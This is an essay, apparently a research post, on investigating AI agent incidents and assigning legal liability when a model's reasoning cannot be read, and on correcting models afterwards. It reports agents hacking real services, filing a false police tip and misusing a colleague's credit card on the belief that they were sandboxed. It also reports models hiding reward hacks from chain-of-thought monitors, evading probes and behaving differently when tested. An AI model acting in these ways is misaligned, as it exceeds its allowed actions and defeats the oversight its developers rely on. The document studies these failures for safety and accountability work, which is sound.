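In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make models more capable if that means losing the ability to scrutinise them. They open with incidents from several developers. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, before the attack on Hugging Face. Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies, and Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

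The police tip illustrates what investigators lose when they cannot read an agent's reasoning. In many legal systems, making a false report is a crime only if the person knows it is false. A log can show that an agent sent the tip and that the tip was untrue, but it may not show whether the agent internally represented the tip as false or the police department as real.

Courts infer a person's knowledge and intent from what the person did and stood to gain, and they could try the same with an agent. But judges and juries draw on their experience of how people behave when they are lying, frightened or confused, and they have no comparable experience of language models. Expert readers repeatedly failed to interpret the 2026 transcripts, which suggests that the intuitions of judges and juries would be unreliable.

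O'Keefe and Winter had already proposed in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. That goal also requires some access to an agent's reasoning, because nobody can tell from actions alone whether an agent complies with laws that depend on knowledge or intent. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* acknowledges another obstacle, that the law imposes duties on persons and AI agents are not persons. For now, accountability has to rest with the people and companies behind the agent.

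Unreadable reasoning could help some of the companies involved avoid blame. The attacker's email and the customer's instructions are in the log, but the developer's contribution is in the weights. The developer usually controls access to those weights, so it can decide who replays the incident. If nobody can establish why the agent paid, people will probably put most of the blame on the mistakes they can see.

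How much accountability suffers depends on what other evidence survives. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) and OpenAI both include actions in their definitions of monitorability, so a model that reasons in vectors can still be monitorable if its operator keeps good logs and allows reruns.

### Liability without a motive

Most liability does not depend on a machine's state of mind, which is the best reply to O'Keefe and Winter. Negligence depends on whether a person or company took reasonable care, and product liability depends largely on whether a product was defective. Criminal liability generally requires a culpable mental state as well as a wrongful act, as Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains, but the mental state is the defendant's. In *Virtual Intelligence and the Accountability Chain*, the newsletter writer chorrocks similarly argues that culpability depends on what the humans behind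 a system knew, not on what the system wanted.

A developer might respond that nobody could have foreseen a harm caused by an obscure chain of computations. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law and personal injury, argues that accepting this defence would misplace responsibility. If courts agree and apply the same reasoning to financial losses, claimants will have to show that payment fraud was a foreseeable kind of harm, but not that the developer could have predicted which hidden states would lead to it.

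The Hugging Face attack shows how much a court could decide without the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had launched the agents without its usual cyber safeguards, and MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running during the tests. People made these decisions, and the company's records can establish them. OpenAI said that monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day earlier, but it was referring to the system it had deployed by the time of its report. A court would therefore also want to know what monitoring OpenAI could have used in July, because OpenAI was not careless if it failed to use a tool it did not have.

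Two experts quoted by Scientific American draw different lessons from such incidents. Mitchell objects that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incidents, since the agents were instructed to hack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, stresses that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. Mitchell's point may be enough to decide who should compensate Hugging Face, but Hobbhahn's is more useful for predicting what the same model will do after its operator repairs the test environment.

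### Causes that the log leaves open

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a way to separate the causes that need evidence about reasoning from those that don't. They borrow from investigations in fields such as aviation, where an accident usually has a chain of causes, and divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

| Group | What it includes | In the invoice case |
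|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools | No check for forged messages, or training that rewarded finishing tasks over following rules |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The forged note, the deadline, and a payment tool that accepted changed accounts |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly | Depends on why the agent paid |

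Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in behaviour, so the term does not imply a human-like mind. If the agent misread the exemption as covering the call, it made an error of understanding. If it knowingly skipped the call, it made an error in decision-making. The case is harder to classify if the agent was deceived by the note. Trusting the note might count as an error of understanding, or as no error if a careful clerk would have believed it too.

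Ezell and colleagues found the same ambiguity in EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information did not show whether Copilot had not recognised the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but Ezell and colleagues say outsiders would need logs, reasoning traces and details of the fix to judge whether it was adequate. Better filtering might be enough if a model misses malicious instructions, but a model that recognises and follows them may need retraining.

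Ezell and colleagues also list 18 kinds of record and mark which causes each can reveal. Only five help with cognitive errors: reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, log metadata such as timestamps, system settings, and access to the model. System settings and model access mainly help investigators reconstruct the incident. Without a readable trace, then, an investigator has the agent's behaviour, its timing and whatever a replay can recover. The list has no separate entry for stored hidden states, although Ezell and colleagues say a severe incident could justify giving investigators access to a model's internals.

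### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

Motive is central to a proposal METR published on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to the summary in METR's *Updates*, the proposal covers the questions an external investigation should answer, the access investigators might need and how to share the findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones.

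The investigators would establish what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training produced them. They would also ask whether the agent might have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned changes would fix the cause. These questions are mainly about future incidents. A court can order compensation for a stolen file without answering any of them, but a developer that misidentifies the motive may correct the wrong behaviour.

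METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) also covers what an agent did to avoid detection. Its examples include lying to users and erasing evidence, which can leave signs in a log. Another is choosing an approach because it is less likely to get the agent caught. An honest agent might choose the same approach because it is quicker, so the log could look the same for both.

Under METR's proposal, researchers would need enough access to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove parts of the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

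The Hugging Face inquiry fell well short of this. OpenAI set the inquiry's terms and limited it to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that METR could not query the research model behind most of the attack, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry also searched METR's 91 pages for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none.

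The inquiry therefore depended almost entirely on transcripts. If the research model had reasoned in vectors, the investigators would have had only tool calls and the agents' messages to each other. They could not have rerun the model or examined decoded hidden states. Hidden states and reruns can make up for a missing trace only if the developer keeps the model available and lets someone use it.

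Outside access is still voluntary. METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too, and leading laboratories have signed an accord at the White House committing them to external auditors. But *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish. A reader commenting on Wijk and colleagues' report asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has to US transport accidents. US law also keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which separates finding a cause from assigning blame. A similar rule for AI could make developers more willing to open their models to investigators, although victims would then have to gather their own evidence.

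### Duties to keep and report evidence

California, New York and Illinois now require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to state authorities. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that these laws do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. A developer could report an incident on time and still have deleted everything an investigator would need for a replay. The laws also target far more serious events than a €48,200 fraud.

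The EU's AI Act is more specific about records. Developers of high-risk systems must make them log events automatically, and both developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An investigator therefore has to check whether the duties applied on the day of the incident. They probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent anyway, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

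For the systems they cover, the logging rules concern events that help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. They do not mention hidden states or written reasoning, so a company could probably comply with an ordinary action log.

The Act's incident rules are more useful for preserving a model. Developers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and then investigate them. They may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until they have informed the authorities. Retraining the only copy of a model could break this rule, because it would make a faithful replay impossible. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately document and report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the EU's code of practice for these models called for root-cause analysis, but that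 the EU had not explained how to do it or what information to use.

Companies' own retention policies can matter more than the law. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. The packaging firm asked about its money three weeks after the payment. Under a 30-day policy, that would leave nine days to ask the developer for the exact tokens the model received. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention for agents that help make financial decisions or can make purchases, even before anyone has reported a problem.

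*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. Insurers could go further and require the evidence package for a replay as a condition of cover. That requirement would apply to ordinary business agents that the AI Act's high-risk rules leave out, but only if companies buy such policies. Most insurance for AI agents today is implicit in policies written for other risks.

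### When evidence is missing

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so most models now in use remain under the older rules. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this.

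Stored hidden states could be relevant evidence, but a developer can't disclose states it never stored, which gives a cautious company a reason not to keep them. According to the directive's introductory text, disclosure can include new documents that a defendant creates by compiling existing evidence. Courts have yet to decide whether this could extend to replaying a model.

A second presumption partly removes the advantage of keeping no records. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or its link to the harm, even after full disclosure, the court must presume the defect or link if the claimant shows that it is likely. Unreadable reasoning could therefore make a case easier for the claimant to win. In practice, this answers part of O'Keefe and Winter's worry, because the developer can be made to pay for a cause that nobody can read,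 although the presumption does not help identify that cause.

The invoice company could not use the directive because it compensates individuals for injury, damage to property not used solely for business, and loss of data not used professionally. A business that has lost money must rely on its contracts or on national negligence law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI.

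In US federal courts, a party must preserve electronically stored information once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it fails to take reasonable care and loses information that cannot be restored or replaced, the judge can order measures to offset the disadvantage to the other side. The judge can tell a jury to assume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it.

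In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ruled that data held briefly in a server's working memory can count as electronically stored information. The court ordered the defendants to start preserving the data but did not punish them for what they had already lost. By the same reasoning, a court might order an operator to start saving hidden states during a dispute. A court is unlikely to penalise the loss of the invoice agent's states, because a processor overwrote them three weeks before anyone expected a lawsuit.

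Once the company learns of the fraud, it can ask the developer in writing to preserve the model version's weights, settings and exact inputs. A developer that then deletes the weights will find it harder to argue that the loss was innocent. If the weights survive, the developer can argue that a replay replaces the missing hidden states, and the dispute becomes how closely the replay matches the original run.

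### What a contested decoder reading would need

Suppose the company sues the developer, and the company's expert relies on a sentence decoded from the replay, "no time for the call before five". Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the company must show that the expert's opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, judges have considered whether a method has been tested, peer reviewed and published, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, and how widely experts accept it. A proposed Rule 707, which federal rulemakers published for comment in August 2025, would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert.

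These rules don't mention hidden states, but they are broad enough to cover a decoder's output and could also cover a readable trace. A model is not a person, so its chain of thought is neither ordinary hearsay nor a confession. A party that offers the trace as proof of why the agent acted would have to address evidence that models do not always write down what produced their behaviour.

A false description can still rebuild a hidden state well, so a decoder's reconstruction score does not measure how often it gets motives wrong. The staged-invoice test for decoders would give a more relevant error rate if the expert extended it from the forged note to all three explanations. The most important error rate is how often a reader who has only the decoded text reports a knowing omission when the reruns point to deception or a misreading.

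The opposing party should be able to repeat the reading independently. Its expert could replay the recorded tokens on different hardware and train a new decoder from different starting guesses. If only one decoder produces the sentence about the deadline, that sentence may come from the decoder's training. The expert would also need the model's weights, and a court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them.

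Choosing a decoder after seeing its result can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a decoder gives a positive reading in 80% of episodes with a knowing omission and 10% of episodes without one. If the chance of a knowing omission was one in three beforehand, a single positive reading raises it to 80%. But suppose the company's expert tried five such decoders and showed the court only one that gave a positive reading. If the decoders' errors are independent, at least one of the five would give a false positive in 41% of episodes without a knowing omission. The court should then put the probability at about 55%, barely above the "more likely than not" standard in most civil cases.

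As with probes, the remedy is to decide in advance which decoder, layer and token positions to use and what wording will count as a positive result, and then to report every attempt. The company should file that plan with the court or give it to the other side before its expert decodes the incident.

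## Correcting the model after an incident

While the company and the developer argue over the lost €48,200, the same model is probably still paying invoices for other customers. To correct it, the developer has to identify the fault, find where training produced it, build cases that reproduce it, change the model and check that the fault is gone. Anthropic did this after its models attacked real systems, and relied on written reasoning for several of the steps.

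### Matching the correction to the cause

A developer that hears about a forged invoice may decide to train the model to detect fraud. Whether that helps depends on why the agent paid:

| Why the agent paid | Training that addresses the cause | Effect of fraud-detection training |
|---|---|---|
| The note deceived it | Forged confirmations, with a reward for checking them against a reliable source | Addresses the cause |
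| It misread the exemption | Rules with narrow exemptions, with a reward for applying them correctly | Stops some frauds, but the agent still skips calls for long-standing suppliers |
| It knowingly skipped the call | Deadlines it can meet only by skipping a check, with a reward for leaving the invoice unpaid | Stops some frauds, but the agent still skips calls when a deadline is close |

The wrong training can look successful. Suppose the agent knowingly skips the call whenever a deadline is close, and training teaches it to recognise 90% of forged invoices. In a test with forged invoices and tight deadlines, payments without a call fall from 100% to 10%. But when a deadline is close, the agent still skips the call for any invoice it thinks is genuine, including the convincing forgeries for which the company needs the call most.

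A developer might find the cause of an incident in one line of a readable trace, but has to rely on reruns and probes when the model reasons in vectors.

Anthropic changed its remedy after revising its diagnosis. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures, which mainly require better-sealed test networks. It later diagnosed recklessness and biased reasoning, which also required changes to training.

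### Anthropic's search for the cause

Claude models learn partly through reinforcement learning in environments, each of which combines a task with an automatic way of scoring the result. To find out whether this training had produced the biased reasoning, Anthropic used language models to flag training episodes in which Claude recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint.

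| Model | Early in training | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

These rates fell for two models and stayed roughly level for the other three, but they should have risen if the environments had consistently rewarded biased reasoning. The flagged episodes were also milder than the incident. In 42% of them, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check what it was doing. In only 0.5%, it argued that the situation wasn't real, as Mythos 5 had while attacking PyPI.

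A narrower search found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. This happened mostly in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. Some of these tasks were faulty and could not be solved, so the model tried guessing passwords or resetting other people's accounts. In another case, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox.

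In training, the model was right to think it was in a simulation, unlike in the incident. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulated environments may bias its models towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure. But this can't be the whole explanation. Within the relevant group of tasks, Mythos 5's rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. Opus 5's late rate was higher, at 0.21%, yet it shows much less biased reasoning in tests.

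Anthropic found no single root cause. The measured rate did not rise, which is some evidence against reinforcement learning as the cause. But the classifiers were judging written reasoning, and Mythos 5's reasoning had already led one of Anthropic's monitors to classify an attack as permitted. *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a podcast summary from The Cognitive Revolution, describes research in which motivated reasoning becomes both more common and better at fooling a monitor as a model's incentives move away from its stated values. A falling rate could therefore mean that the model is less biased or that its reasoning is more persuasive.

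The fault may also predate reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from the combination of its initial training on text and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Mythos 5's rate was highest early in reinforcement learning, which is consistent with an earlier origin.

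With a model that reasons in vectors, the developer would have no written arguments to classify. It could run a probe over the training episodes, but if only 0.025% of them were true cases, a probe that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would find 225 true cases per million episodes along with about 10,000 false ones. Hidden states also change during training, so the developer might need a new probe for each stage. It would probably do better to save copies of the model throughout training, run them all on the same test and look for the point where their actions change.

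### Reproducing the fault

A developer can measure whether a correction works only with cases that reliably reproduce the fault. Anthropic built hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and had an automated auditor run them on a simulated internet. Anthropic counted how many runs contained at least one severely harmful action, such as publishing a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. A separate test of biased reasoning used five runs of each of 12 scenarios, and a model graded the results from 1 (best) to 10.

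| Model | Average biased-reasoning score | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 4.5 to 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 4.5 to 4.7 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 1.7 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 1.6 | 33% |

The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, had much better bias scores than Mythos 5 and took harmful actions much less often. But Opus 4.7, which had a worse bias score than Mythos 5, took harmful actions about a quarter as often as Mythos 5 and less often than even Opus 5. Biased reasoning therefore cannot be the only thing that determines whether a model does harm, and a developer that measured success by the bias score alone could correct the reasoning and leave much of the harmful behaviour in place.

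The rates of harmful action are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the auditor tries to elicit misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the model also appeared to treat some part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. Since the exercise was a simulation, the remaining rate of about 30% for the newer models may overstate how often they would harm real targets.

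Anthropic could have counted the harmful actions without reading any reasoning, but it needed the reasoning to learn what the models had concluded about their environment. A probe trained on real and simulated systems might partly replace the reasoning, but it might detect clues that the environment was simulated whether or not the model had drawn that conclusion.

Replays of the original incidents gave less consistent results. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23%. But Opus 5 almost always carried on from the point where the internal research model had started attacking its target's neighbours.

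A developer can also try to reproduce a fault by recreating its suspected cause. Researchers at Anthropic suspected reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task properly. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes how they trained a model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 environments they knew allowed such cheating. Hacker-Opus attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did. The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to attacks of this kind, but not that it caused Mythos 5's attack. The comparison uses only the models' actions, so it would work just as well for a model that reasons in vectors.

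### Changing what the model learns

The best-supported correction in Anthropic's account is training on alignment environments. In one kind, developers add a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible. They reward the model only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle.

When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early forms of a few such environments, and it trained one version of the model with them and one without. It also penalized the second version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its slightly worse alignment results were within the normal variation between runs, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers removing the environments a mistake.

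A later experiment compared two continuations of the same half-trained model on the biased-reasoning test:

- The half-trained model had an average score of 5.2.
- The continuation that became the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.
- The continuation with a wider range of alignment environments scored 2.8.

The score fell by 1.1 points in the released model's training and by 2.4 points with more alignment environments. This is good evidence that the environments helped, although the penalty for clarifying questions may explain part of the difference if only one continuation received it. Such a penalty could be particularly harmful for the invoice agent, which should have asked an employee to make a call.

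The developer could build a similar environment for payments. In it, no employee is free to call the supplier before five o'clock, and the agent earns its reward by leaving the invoice unpaid and reporting why. The scorer only has to check the payment system and the report, so it would also work for a model that reasons in vectors.

Sometimes a developer can undo the training that caused a fault. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning in February, after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic resumed from an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems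 such as reward hacking and broken tasks. The notes were in the model's visible output, so Anthropic could have noticed them without reading its chain of thought.

Written reasoning was essential to other parts of the investigation. Anthropic classified it in both searches of the training episodes, and the biased-reasoning test depends on it. That test provided the evidence that alignment environments work, so if the models had reasoned in vectors, Anthropic would have had to judge the environments by the models' actions alone.

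### Finding training data through hidden states

Hidden states can help locate the training examples behind a fault. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2, an open model that refused most harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as a 50-word limit. The model had learned this behaviour from preference training on 378,341 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

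To find the responsible pairs, the researchers computed two kinds of vector:

v_behaviour = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

v_d = ā(p_d, r_d⁺) − ā(p_d, r_d⁻)

Here p is a prompt, r₀ is the model's answer before preference training and r₁ is its answer afterwards. The vector ā is the average hidden state over an answer's tokens at one layer, always computed with the model from before preference training. In the second line, r_d⁺ and r_d⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers in training pair d. Each pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is high when they point in nearly the same direction. A high score suggests that the pair pushed the model towards the new behaviour.

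The researchers averaged the behaviour vector over 150 prompts and ranked all the training pairs. They then changed 30,000 pairs and retrained the model. Removing the top-ranked pairs cut harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers instead cut harmful answers by 78%, to 1.7%. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model judge every pair.

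Retraining matters because similarity alone doesn't establish a cause. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which also retrieves training data by similarity, explicitly makes no claim that the retrieved examples influenced the output. Fully retraining a large commercial model to test each suspicion could be too expensive.

In the invoice case, a search based on comparing paying with asking for a call might return a mixture of training examples about trust, rules and deadlines, because all three explanations involve the same two actions. It would be better to stage invoices, use reruns to establish why the agent paid each one, and compute a separate vector for each cause. OLMo 2 doesn't use continuous thoughts, so it is also uncertain how well the method would work on them.

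If the developer can't name the fault, it can group prompts and training pairs by similarity and inspect the groups. Xiao and Aranguri found the harmful behaviour this way, along with harmless changes such as more bold titles.

### Steering and training on internal features

Steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs, without changing its weights. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested steering on Coconut and CODI models with up to 8 billion parameters. One version of their method learns a mapping from continuous thoughts to the hidden states of written reasoning, then moves each thought slightly toward those states.

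Steering improved accuracy on mathematics and commonsense questions by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. For example, the accuracy of CODI on Qwen3-8B rose from 62.1% to 63.5% on school arithmetic problems. Removing every thought changed only 10.7% of answers in Chang and colleagues' tests, although they describe the thoughts as faithful encodings of reasoning steps. Small gains on such questions do not show that steering can correct a safety fault.

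Steering the invoice agent would also require knowing why it paid. The developer could add a vector that represents "nobody has made the call" before every payment. This might help if the agent had believed the forged note. It would do little if the agent thought no call was necessary, or if it already represented that nobody had made the call and paid anyway.

A developer can also use internal features during training. Xiao and Aranguri describe a 2025 method called persona vectors. It finds directions in hidden states that correspond to traits such as flattery, and uses them to predict and reduce unwanted changes during fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues suggest that the signals they used for steering could guide the training of latent-reasoning models, but leave this to future work. Of the experiments described here, therefore, only their steering experiments involve models that reason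 in vectors.

### Training against the instrument

If developers penalise a model using the chain of thought or probe that revealed a fault, the model can avoid the penalty by dropping either the behaviour or the signs of it. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, found that adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward could produce better-behaved agents when the pressure was light. With enough pressure, models learned to hide their intent, as thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

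Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a similar case. To estimate the effect of training on the chain of thought, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. According to passages quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

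To see what these figures mean together, suppose the model started with 100 hacks and the number rose by the same 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A developer that counted suspicious words would report a 61% improvement, even though the number of hacks rose by a quarter and unmentioned hacks quadrupled. In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

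*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's policy of avoiding training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Before its April freeze, Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to accidentally train on the chain of thought. When it later added a classifier to reinforcement learning to catch escape attempts, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

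Probes on hidden states have the same weakness. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) trained ordinary language models to evade probes. The models learned to evade probes that averaged their scores over all tokens, but were less successful against probes that used the highest score or learned which tokens to attend to. There is less evidence about decoders. A natural language autoencoder can rebuild a hidden state accurately from a false description, so a model under training pressure might learn to produce states that decode to something harmless. This is an inference from the decoder's known errors, not a measured result.

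Making a detector unreliable would do more harm with a model that reasons in vectors, because the developer has no readable trace to check the detector against. Filtering training data with a probe is probably less risky than rewarding low probe scores, since filtering doesn't directly reward the model for changing its score. The developer should still keep at least one probe or decoder out of training and use it only to check the result.

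A developer can also train the model to disclose more. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues taught a model to acknowledge when hints in a prompt had influenced it, then trained it in environments that rewarded following misleading hints. Afterwards, 6% of its responses were undetected reward hacks, compared with 88% for a model that hadn't first been taught to acknowledge hints. The model still exploited the hints, but it usually admitted doing so. A model that reasons in vectors has no written reasoning to train in this way, though a developer could try to teach it to admit such influences in its final answers.

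### Checking whether the fault is gone or hidden

A corrected model should pass tests that weren't used in its training, and those tests should vary the conditions that might trigger the fault. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that Hacker-Opus behaved no worse than the regular model on tasks that didn't involve hacking or grading. It refused requests such as helping with a terrorist plot or escaping onto the internet. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

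Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback that goes beyond the scenario in front of the model. It warns that models may stop putting this reasoning into readable words as training continues. A developer can set aside runs in which a model wrote that it was being tested, but if models stop writing this, the developer would need a probe for test awareness and would have to keep that probe out of training too.

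Asking the corrected model about its conduct gives only limited reassurance. When Anthropic showed Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 the incident transcripts, both almost always agreed that the reasoning was biased. But they were judging another model's actions, and might be less frank about their own.

Outside tests of behaviour are useful because they don't depend on the developer's instruments. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities to cheat each day would cheat at least once on about 55% of days.

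For the invoice agent, the developer could run the original and corrected models on new staged invoices that combine forged notes, ambiguous exemptions and tight deadlines. Half the episodes should mention that an auditor will review the payments. If the corrected agent asks for a call when the audit is mentioned but still pays without one when it isn't, the retraining has not removed the fault.
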